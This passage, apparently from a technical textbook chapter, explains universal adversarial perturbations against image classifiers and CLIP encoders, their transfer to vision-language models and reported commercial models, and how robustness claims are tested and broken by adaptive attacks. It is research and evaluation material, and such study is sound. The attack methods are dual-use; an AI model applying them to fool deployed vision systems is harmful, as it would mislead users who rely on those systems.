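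$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_x\big[\,C(x+\delta) \ne C(x)\,\big] \ge r$$

Here x is a random image of the kind the classifier normally receives, ε is the budget, and r is the share of images on which the attacker wants to fool the classifier, such as 80%. The probability on the left of the second condition is called the fooling rate. It counts every changed answer, including an occasional change from a wrong label to the correct one, so it is not the same as 100% minus the robust accuracy.

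Unlike a per-image attacker, a universal attacker has to choose δ before seeing the picture, but can then attack a new picture with one addition per pixel value, without computing a gradient or accessing the model.

### Building one perturbation image by image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built the perturbation up from a set of training images:

1. Start with δ = 0 and take the first image x.
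2. If x + δ already gets a different label from x, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that moves x + δ across the decision boundary, the surface in pixel space where the classifier's answer changes. Add this change to δ.
4. Project δ back into the budget and take the next image.
5. Keep passing through the set until the fooling rate on it reaches r.

Nobody can solve step 3 exactly for a deep network, so they used DeepFool, a fast per-image attack that finds an approximate answer.

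An example with two pixel values and three images shows how the changes accumulate. Image A changes label when the first value rises by 2, image B when 0.6 times the first increase plus 0.8 times the second reaches 2, and image C when the second value rises by 1. For A, the algorithm sets δ to (2, 0). This gives B 1.2 of the required 2, so the algorithm adds only (0.48, 0.64). C then needs another 0.36 in the second value, making the final perturbation (2.48, 1.00), with an L2 length of 2.67. The sum of the three per-image perturbations would also change all three labels, but its length would be 4.12.

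A universal perturbation can be small only if the nearest decision boundaries lie in similar directions from many images. If the shortest paths from k images to their boundaries were all at right angles to one another and each had length d, the shortest perturbation crossing all k boundaries would have length d√k. For many thousands of images, that would be far too large.

On ImageNet, the researchers built each perturbation from 10,000 training images, ten per class, with an L-infinity budget of 10/255. Fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images, which were not used to build the perturbations, were at most two percentage points lower than on the training images. Even a perturbation built from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's prediction on more than 30% of the validation set.

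The next table gives the fooling rate of each perturbation on each of the six networks. Bold entries are for the network on which the researchers computed the perturbation.

| Computed on | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | **84.0%** | 50.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.5% | **78.9%** | 39.8% | 39.2% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
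| VGG-19 | 58.0% | 53.6% | **77.8%** | 73.5% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 56.5% | 73.1% | **78.3%** | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| CaffeNet | 48.0% | 47.7% | 39.9% | 39.9% | **93.3%** | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 47.4% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 71.8% | **93.7%** |

On average, a perturbation fools the network it was computed on for about 84% of images and the other networks for about 52%. Transfer is best between closely related networks such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, and it can be stronger in one direction than the other. The VGG-16 perturbation fools ResNet-152 on 63.4% of images, but the ResNet-152 perturbation fools VGG-16 on only 47.0%. All six networks were trained on the same ImageNet training set, which probably makes transfer easier than it would be against an unknown commercial model.

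The perturbations are not unique. Shuffling the training images gave five different perturbations for GoogLeNet, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. But perturbed images from many classes ended up with the same few wrong labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called dominant labels. They suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the image space.

### Optimising over batches

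The image-by-image algorithm treats each picture as a separate problem. Later methods usually train the perturbation as one would train a network's weights, by solving

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\ell(x+\delta)\,\big]$$

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the attack succeeds. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, drew 32 random images at each step, averaged their gradients with respect to δ, updated δ with the standard optimiser Adam and rescaled it to the budget. They did this 1,000 times.

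Their loss function matters as much as the batching. For a target class t, the loss falls as the network's score for t rises, until t leads every other class by a fixed margin. Past that margin, an image contributes nothing to the gradient. Without this limit, the optimiser could keep lowering the average loss by making the network more certain about images it already misclassifies, while other images remained correctly classified.

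Another approach trains a generator, a neural network that outputs the perturbation. The attacker updates the generator's weights instead of the pixels of δ. Data-free methods require the victim network but none of its training images. One, Fast Feature Fool, looks for a perturbation that produces the strongest possible activations in every layer. Zhang and colleagues compared these methods at a budget of 10/255, defining the fooling rate as the share of images misclassified.

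| Method | Images used | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image by image, with DeepFool | ImageNet | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| Trained generator (GAP) | ImageNet | 82.7% | 83.7% | 80.1% |
| Batches | ImageNet | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | 56.4% | 47.1% | 43.6% |
| Batches, targeted | COCO photographs | 76.8% | 92.2% | 91.6% |

The last row counts any wrong answer as a success, although its perturbations were designed to push every image towards one chosen class. The result is an average over eight choices of class. Zhang and colleagues made these perturbations using photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset, instead of ImageNet. Two other non-ImageNet datasets worked about as well as COCO, and all three were nearly as good as ImageNet. Plain white images and random noise did worse. The attacker therefore needs realistic pictures, but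 not necessarily pictures of the classes the model was trained to recognise.

Targeted universal perturbations transfer much less well than these totals suggest. Zhang and colleagues made perturbations targeting the class "sea lion" on five networks and tested each on the other four. The perturbations caused errors on 35% to 83% of images, but produced the answer "sea lion" less than 2% of the time, except between VGG-19 and VGG-16. The rate was 44.5% from VGG-19 to VGG-16 and 13.7% in the other direction.

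### Why one direction fools many images

In the ImageNet experiments, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, random noise needs an L2 length of about 78 to change CaffeNet's prediction on a typical image. The shortest per-image perturbation is about √n times smaller, where n is the number of pixel values, or roughly 0.2. A universal perturbation of length 7.8 fooled CaffeNet on 85% of the validation images, while random noise of the same length fooled it on only 10%. The universal perturbation is therefore about 40 times as long as the shortest per-image perturbation, but only a tenth as long as the noise needed to change a typical prediction. If the decision boundaries near different images had unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would be about as long as that noise.

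Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore looked for shared directions. The shortest path from an image to the decision boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces at that point. They collected these paths for many images and found that a relatively small number of dimensions captured most of them. Adding a random vector of length 7.8 from the 100 most important dimensions fooled the classifier on 38% of new images. This is nearly four times the rate for ordinary noise, but less than half the rate for the perturbation their algorithm found.

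In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) looked for the rest of the explanation in the curvature of the decision boundary. They first proved that flat boundaries are enough for universal perturbations to exist if the shortest perturbations that move images across the boundary lie in a space of m dimensions. The length of the universal perturbation then grows with √m instead of √n, where n is the number of input dimensions. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, m is at most 999. In deep networks m is larger than the number of classes, so the flat model permits universal perturbations but doesn't explain why they are so small.

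Universal perturbations can be smaller when the decision boundary is curved. Suppose the shortest route from an image to the boundary is 1 unit long. If the boundary is flat, moving the image at right angles to that route never changes the model's answer. But if the boundary bends around the image like a circle with a diameter of 101 units, the same sideways move reaches it after √(1 × 100), or 10, units in either direction, by the geometry of chords. This works whichever way the shortest route points, as long as the boundary curves in the sideways direction. If the boundaries near many images all curve along the same direction, one perturbation along it can make the model misclassify all of them.

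The theorem makes this precise. Suppose that in most directions of some m-dimensional space, the boundary near almost every image has a curvature of at least κ, where a larger κ means a tighter bend. Leaving out the directions where this fails, some universal perturbation then fools all but a share q of images and has a length of at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/q)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

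times the shortest per-image distance. The second term is the sideways distance in the circle example. The first allows for a direction that points partly away from some images' boundaries, and it shrinks as m grows. With κ = 0.01, m = 100 and q = 0.1, the bound is about 34.5.

To test the theory, the researchers measured how the decision boundary of LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, curved near 100 training images. They then drew random vectors from the space spanned by the directions with the greatest average curvature. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images at a fifth of the length that noise would need. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors drawn only from the shortest routes to the boundary, as the flat model suggests, fooled fewer images. The curved directions also partly agreed between two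 CIFAR-10 networks, which would explain why perturbations transfer between models.

This result may be compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, although the two seem to conflict. The boundary was nearly flat in random directions, and strongly curved directions were rare. Flatness could therefore explain most per-image examples, while a few shared curved directions explain the universal ones. The empirical evidence is weaker than the theorem because the numerical test used one small network, and the ImageNet evidence is mainly plotted slices through the boundaries of older networks.

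To study what a network computes from a perturbation, Zhang and colleagues gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 classes each time. They measured how closely each part's scores correlated with the sum's. For two ordinary photographs added together, this shows which one dominates. In one example the correlations were 0.88 and 0.19, and the network gave the sum the first photograph's label. In a test of 1,000 random pairs, the network gave 445 sums the label of one of their two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph had the higher correlation.

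When a universal "sea lion" perturbation was added to a photograph, VGG-19's scores for the sum followed its scores for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with its scores for the photograph alone was close to zero. The photograph completely dominates what a person sees, but in VGG-19 it acted like background noise. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the photograph, though less strongly. With per-image perturbations made by PGD, the scores for the sum had little correlation with those for the perturbation, and the photograph's scores were largely preserved. Such a perturbation seems to form misleading features only in combination with the image it was made for.

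This account explains why COCO photographs could replace ImageNet. If images are only background, any varied set of realistic backgrounds should work. The account also fits the idea of fragile but predictive features, although a universal perturbation contains the whole pattern itself. It doesn't explain why a network responds so strongly to a pattern of ten brightness steps.

The geometric and feature accounts could both be right, but they lead to different predictions about subtracting δ from an image instead of adding it. Curvature is the same in both directions, so if δ fools the network on most images because of curvature, −δ should work about as well. If δ works because the network detects a faint sea lion in it, there is no obvious reason for the network to detect one in −δ.

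### Images, models and tasks

A perturbation δ can be universal in at least three senses. Universality over images means that the same δ works on new pictures, and a stricter test takes those pictures from a different dataset. Universality over models means that δ transfers to networks the attacker did not use. Universality over tasks means that a δ that spoils classification also spoils other tasks, such as image search or captioning. The ImageNet experiments established the first kind firmly and the second in part, but did not test the third.

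AdvCLIP, an early universal attack on CLIP, disrupts several tasks at once by targeting the image encoder they share. The attacker has the original encoder but not the version the victim has adapted for a particular task. A later method, Doubly-UAP, also requires access to the victim's model. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) write that both methods work across images and tasks but not across models. When they tried AdvCLIP's perturbations on nine other encoders, classification accuracy fell by only about 3% of its clean value.

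C-PGC, by Fang and colleagues, also aims to fool other models. It trains a perturbation generator to break the match between images and their captions, roughly the reverse of how CLIP learns. Its effect on the same nine encoders depended heavily on the surrogate model. It cut accuracy by 51.6% of its clean value with CLIP ViT-B/16, but by only 24.3% with a CLIP model built on the older ResNet-101. The 51.6% reduction was the best average of any earlier method in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Meta-UAP, which uses three ordinary ImageNet classifiers and no CLIP model, came close at 50.8%.

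### X-Transfer: one perturbation from many encoders

X-Transfer, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, has a simpler loss than C-PGC but a much larger supply of surrogates. It looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)\right]$$

where f₁ to f_k are the image encoders in use at that step. This is the untargeted embedding attack from the previous section, averaged over images and encoders, with cosine similarity in place of squared distance. It needs no captions or labels. The average runs over losses and not over embeddings, so the encoders may have embeddings of different lengths. The budget is 12/255, and δ starts as random noise.

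Running every surrogate at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer keeps a pool of N encoders and uses only k of them at a time. The three versions have pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders and use 4, 8 and 16 per step. To choose them, Huang and colleagues borrowed a rule for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play without knowing how well each one pays. The rule gives encoder i the score

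$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

R_i is a running average of the encoder's recent loss, n_i is the number of times the method has chosen that encoder, and n is the total number of choices so far. A high loss means the perturbed embedding is still close to the clean one, so the first term favours encoders that δ has not yet fooled. The second term favours encoders the method has rarely chosen.

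Suppose the method has made 1,000 choices. It has chosen encoder A 100 times, with an average loss of 0.30, and encoder B 40 times, with an average loss of 0.20. A scores 0.30 + 0.37 = 0.67 and B scores 0.20 + 0.59 = 0.79, so B ranks higher, although δ fools B better than it fools A. After choosing the k highest-scoring encoders, the method takes a signed gradient step of 0.5/255 on their average loss and projects δ back into the budget. It goes through ImageNet once in batches of 1,024 images, which takes about 1,250 steps.

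Huang and colleagues tested the result on nine encoders that were not in any pool. Five were CLIP models from OpenAI, and the other four came from other groups with different training methods or data. The researchers defined the attack success rate as the share of the clean score that the perturbation removes:

$$\frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{adv}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

For classification, the score s is accuracy. If accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, the success rate is 50%. The table gives averages over the nine encoders. The last column shows how often an image still retrieves a correct caption as its first result.

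| Attack | Eight classification datasets | ImageNet alone | Finding captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC, best version | 51.6% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| X-Transfer's loss, one surrogate | 48.4% | 31.2% | 42.3% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 63.7% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 70.1% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 71.8% |

An encoder with 70% clean accuracy on ImageNet would drop to about 26% at the success rate of the largest pool. This is serious damage from a single pattern made without access to the target model, but per-image white-box attacks do far more damage to undefended CLIP with a third of the perturbation budget.

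A few easily attacked datasets raise the average success rate. The rate is 97.8% on CIFAR-100 but only 57.1% on STL-10. On CIFAR-100, one of OpenAI's encoders classified 99.2% of the perturbed images as "ray", one of the dataset's 100 classes. Giving every image the same label yields only 1% accuracy.

Most of the gain comes from using many encoders. With a single surrogate, X-Transfer's loss does slightly worse than C-PGC. A pool of 16 adds nearly 21 points, doubling the pool to 32 adds another 4.4, and doubling it again to 64 adds only 2.0. The bandit rule for choosing encoders has a modest effect, raising the result with the pool of 16 from 66.9% under random selection to 69.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute the method's success mainly to its measure of which encoders remain unfooled, but in their results the pool contributes more.

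A large pool of surrogate encoders does not help every loss. Combining the same pool of 16 with the loss from ETU, an earlier attack designed for CLIP, gave a success rate of 48.2%, slightly below ETU's rate with one surrogate. The method's main practical advantage is that it needs little compute. Using one encoder from the pool per step took 0.3 GPU-days and worked about as well as using all 16, which took 8.0.

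The perturbations look faintly like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, but CLIP models don't seem to recognise buildings in them. One encoder most often predicted "cheese factory" for a set of scene images and predicted several cheese dishes for a set of food images. Encoders fine-tuned on satellite images produced patterns resembling satellite images, whether the attack optimised δ over satellite images or ImageNet. The pattern therefore reflects what the encoders learned more than the images used to make it, as expected under the feature account.

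### Weaker results on some language models

The same perturbations also affect language models that take images as input, although the attack uses no language model. The next table gives success rates for the 64-encoder version. For captions, s is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. For questions, s is answer accuracy.

| Model | Image encoder | COCO captions, best earlier attack | COCO captions, X-Transfer | Questions (OK-VQA) | Questions (VizWiz) |
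|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 22.9% | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 17.2% | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 13.0% | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 12.1% | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |

X-Transfer lowers caption scores far more than earlier attacks do, but LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 still lose less than a third of their scores. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, X-Transfer has almost no effect on MiniGPT-4. An older attack made for ImageNet classifiers does better there, at 8.7%.

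OpenFlamingo and LLaVA share an encoder, as do BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, but in each pair one model loses about twice as much of its caption score as the other. The damage therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses the embeddings. Image size may contribute in the second pair, because Huang and colleagues made δ at 224 by 224 pixels and stretched it to 364 by 364 for BLIP-2 and 448 by 448 for MiniGPT-4. Image size cannot explain the difference in the first pair, because both models received images of the original size.

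### Universal perturbations with a chosen answer

X-Transfer also has a targeted version, which pulls every perturbed image towards the embedding of one sentence. Huang and colleagues tried ten sentences, adding each to the class list. With the largest pool, the nine encoders matched 80.4% of images to the attacker's sentence on average, and 57.2% on ImageNet. The sea lion perturbations from 2020 were much less effective across unrelated networks, though the encoders and budgets differ.

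The language models' captions reflected the target sentences only loosely, and word-for-word overlap was low on average. When the target was "A great white shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA described one city view as a shark flying over a city. The targeted perturbations still damaged COCO captions more than the untargeted ones on three of the four models, with BLIP-2 the exception. LLaVA's caption score fell by 45.9% with targeted perturbations and by 29.6% with untargeted ones. Perhaps a clear false subject displaces a picture's real content more effectively than a general push away from it, which would agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that targeted perturbations dominate more strongly.

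*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) achieves transfer without a large pool of models. Its attack, UnivIntruder, uses a single public CLIP model. The attacker knows the names of the victim model's classes and has a public set of labelled pictures, which may come from a very different source than the victim's training data. The attacker sends no queries to the victim.

UnivIntruder compares changes in embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves. For a public picture x with label y, and for each class c in the victim's list, it computes

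$$a = f(T(x+\delta)) - f(x), \qquad b_c = g(c) - g(y)$$

where f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders and T is a random change of scale, rotation or position. The vector a records how the attack has moved the image, and b_c is the corresponding move from the picture's own label to class c. The optimiser adjusts δ until a matches the move to the target class better than the moves to the other classes. Subtracting f(x) removes much of what is peculiar to the public pictures, so δ is less likely to depend on them. The random changes make it harder for δ to rely on details of one encoder.

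Xu and colleagues tested 85 models on four datasets. On normally trained models, their attack produced the chosen class at best 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85.1% on ImageNet. They also report success rates of up to 84% on image search services such as Google's and Baidu's, and up to 80% on commercial models including GPT-4 and Claude-3.5. These are best cases, so they are not comparable with X-Transfer's averages, but they show that one surrogate model, used well, can be enough to fool some victim systems.

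An attacker who can query the victim model can also start from this perturbation, which reduces the number of queries by nearly 80%. If CLIP does not recognize a class name, the attacker can represent the class with as few as four example images, and Xu and colleagues still report success rates above 90%.

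## How robustness is measured and certified

True robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever perturbation within the budget an attacker adds. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers approach this number from two sides. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one proves nothing, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A certificate, which guarantees that no perturbation below a given size changes the model's answer on a given image, provides a lower bound:

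$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

For a few models, the proven lower bound on accuracy under attack is close to the upper bound measured by actual attacks. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network, trained to be easy to verify, with a proven accuracy of 32.24% at a perturbation size of 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Only about 40 of the 10,000 test images are neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. However, this training limits the network's accuracy on unmodified images to 44.73%. The strongest networks on the same list score above 70% under attack, but the list gives no proven accuracy for them.

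A proven lower bound on accuracy can also be used to judge an attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe an MNIST network with a proven accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. Its developers reported 96.38% under their own attack, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. The developers' attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 2.4% of the images, while AutoAttack missed them for at most 0.64%.

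### Gradient masking

PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss. A defence can make PGD fail by making the gradient useless, without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Rounding alone can make a gradient-based attack such as PGD fail. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1. The first class gets a probability of 87%, and the cross-entropy loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, but the probability now differs from 1 by only about e⁻²⁰⁰. A computer rounds it to exactly 1, so the gradient becomes zero and PGD cannot make progress. Croce and Hein found nearly this situation in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

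In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguished three ways a defence's design can mask gradients. Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding, which have no useful slope. Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the image or the network, which make each measured slope unreliable. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as running a network repeatedly on its own output.

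Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set in the original papers. The other two were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a closely related method.

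Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that a defence is masking gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

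They warned that the list might not cover every case, but many later papers treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this use, particularly for defences that inject random noise. A defence can show none of the signs and still appear robust because of gradient masking.

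### Two ways to recover a useful gradient

The remedy for shattered gradients is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Many defences first clean the image with a function g and then classify the result with a network f. If g changes the image only slightly, an attacker can run the full defence forwards but treat g as if it did nothing on the way back:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

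Suppose g rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, and one pixel has the value 0.43. The network receives 0.4 and would still receive 0.4 if the pixel rose to 0.44, so the true slope is zero. BPDA instead measures the network's slope at 0.4 and uses it as the pixel's slope. If that slope is positive, a few steps raise the pixel above 0.45, and the network receives 0.5.

If g makes more than small changes to the image, the attacker substitutes another smooth function that approximates it. The substitute's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found it important to keep the real g on the forward pass. Using the substitute on both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and ineffective against another.

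Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. If a defence applies a random transformation t before classifying, the attacker averages the gradient over n draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

If a pixel's average slope is 0.1 and single measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, one measurement gives the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of 100 measurements has a standard deviation of 0.1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time. Averaging therefore raises the attack from 8% to 68% of its full effect, according to the formula for disagreeing signs in the discussion of transfer.

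### Why an adaptive attack has to be designed by hand

After 2018, researchers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which take account of how the defence works. The practice spread from almost no papers in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these better-tested defences were robust. They chose thirteen from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to illustrate different ideas, and circumvented them all. For most of the defences, accuracy under attack fell to that of a model without the defence. Every group whose defence was tested acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

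The attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting the attack to the new one. Others had maximised a loss whose highest value did not guarantee a changed label, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Several papers had combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues often found it weaker than plain adversarial training, because a model trained against an attack that fails to find adversarial examples does not learn to resist them.

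One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the class scores change abruptly and their local slope is little help in predicting them.

No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They judged every paper's evaluation too weak to show that its defence helped, but did not claim that the underlying ideas were worthless.

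### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

A hand-made attack for every defence takes expert time, and its result depends on the expert. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in the same year, gives up some strength for a test that anyone can run without choosing settings. It has four parts:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or when progress stops, and then resumes from the best point so far.
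2. APGD with a targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss runs once for each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again for nine target classes.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

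The loss in the second part addresses the scaling problem described above. In its untargeted form, with z_y as the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ as the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If the correct class scores 5 and the other two classes score 3 and 1, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so a defender can't flatten it by scaling up the scores.

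Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that have no random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, where it came within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models against each part of AutoAttack, at budgets of 8/255 or very close to it. The last row is a model by Pang and colleagues.

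| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logits ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

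On the adversarially trained model in the first row, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point, and the gradient-free attack is weaker, as expected. The other rows show why one attack is not enough. FAB did not fool k-winners-take-all on any image, while random search, which ignores gradients, reduced its accuracy to 20.44%. A gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient attack is one of the five warning signs. Even AutoAttack's 18.50% overestimated this model's robust accuracy, which RobustBench now lists as 7.40% after a longer run with 30 restarts of Square Attack.

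Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench uses it as the standard test and addresses this limitation by restricting which models it accepts. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues require that a model generally have nonzero gradients with respect to the image, produce its output without randomness, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions correspond closely to the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that, under these restrictions, a fixed set of attacks can estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks. They still welcome adaptive results, and the ranking shows each model's AutoAttack accuracy alongside the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for it.

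### MeanSparse: a record that an adaptive attack removed

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, proposed a low-compute addition to networks that have already been adversarially trained. The method computes the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel over the training images, then replaces any value within α standard deviations of the mean with the mean. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

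Adding the operator to the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, a record, with almost no change in clean accuracy. But the operator masks gradients. With a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 and α = 0.25, it changes every value from 0.45 to 0.55 to 0.5. The slope at 0.54 is therefore zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate that raising the value to 0.56 would change the input to the next layer.

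Amini and colleagues pointed out the masking themselves and ran two checks on a smaller network, a ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the operator raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive attack whose loss included a penalty for changing the features the operator would block. The operator still appeared to help, as accuracy was 53.56% with it and 51.56% for the original network.

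Neither Square Attack nor the adaptive attack was a strong enough check. The original ResNet-18's accuracy was more than eight points higher under Square Attack than under APGD, and a gain against a weak attack is little evidence of worst-case robustness. The adaptive attack added a loss term to avoid the blocked features but still computed its gradients through an operator with zero slope. Tramèr and colleagues had advised against adding such terms unless they are necessary.

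RobustBench now lists the record model at 73.10%, the result of APGD with BPDA. This is 0.61 points below the same network without MeanSparse. A second network with MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, about two points below its score of 71.07% without it. There is therefore no longer evidence that MeanSparse benefits these two networks. It is less clear that MeanSparse does harm, because 0.61 points is only 61 images and all these figures are upper bounds. MeanSparse met the admission rules even though it masked part of the gradient, because it is deterministic, contains no optimisation loop and has non-zero gradients for many features.

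### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and its two re-evaluations

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, describes a defence that does not use adversarial training. The model receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise. Small classifiers attached to several of its layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers, and finally takes a high-ranking value for each class, such as the third highest. This prevents extremely high scores from a single layer from determining the answer.

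Attacks on the defence changed images in ways that people could interpret, so that an attack towards a class added visible features of that class. Robust networks often behave this way, which suggested that the defence's gradients were sound.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the model from the published code and found severe gradient masking. They first tested the original attack by replacing the model's last layer with one built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the images.

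They then built a stronger attack in stages. They raised PGD to 500 steps, computed the perturbations on a copy of the model with CrossMax replaced by a plain average, and added EOT. Finally, they tuned the loss, the number of steps, and the number of gradient samples. The percentages below are accuracies on 100 test images at a perturbation bound of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
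| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| With CrossMax replaced by an average | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |

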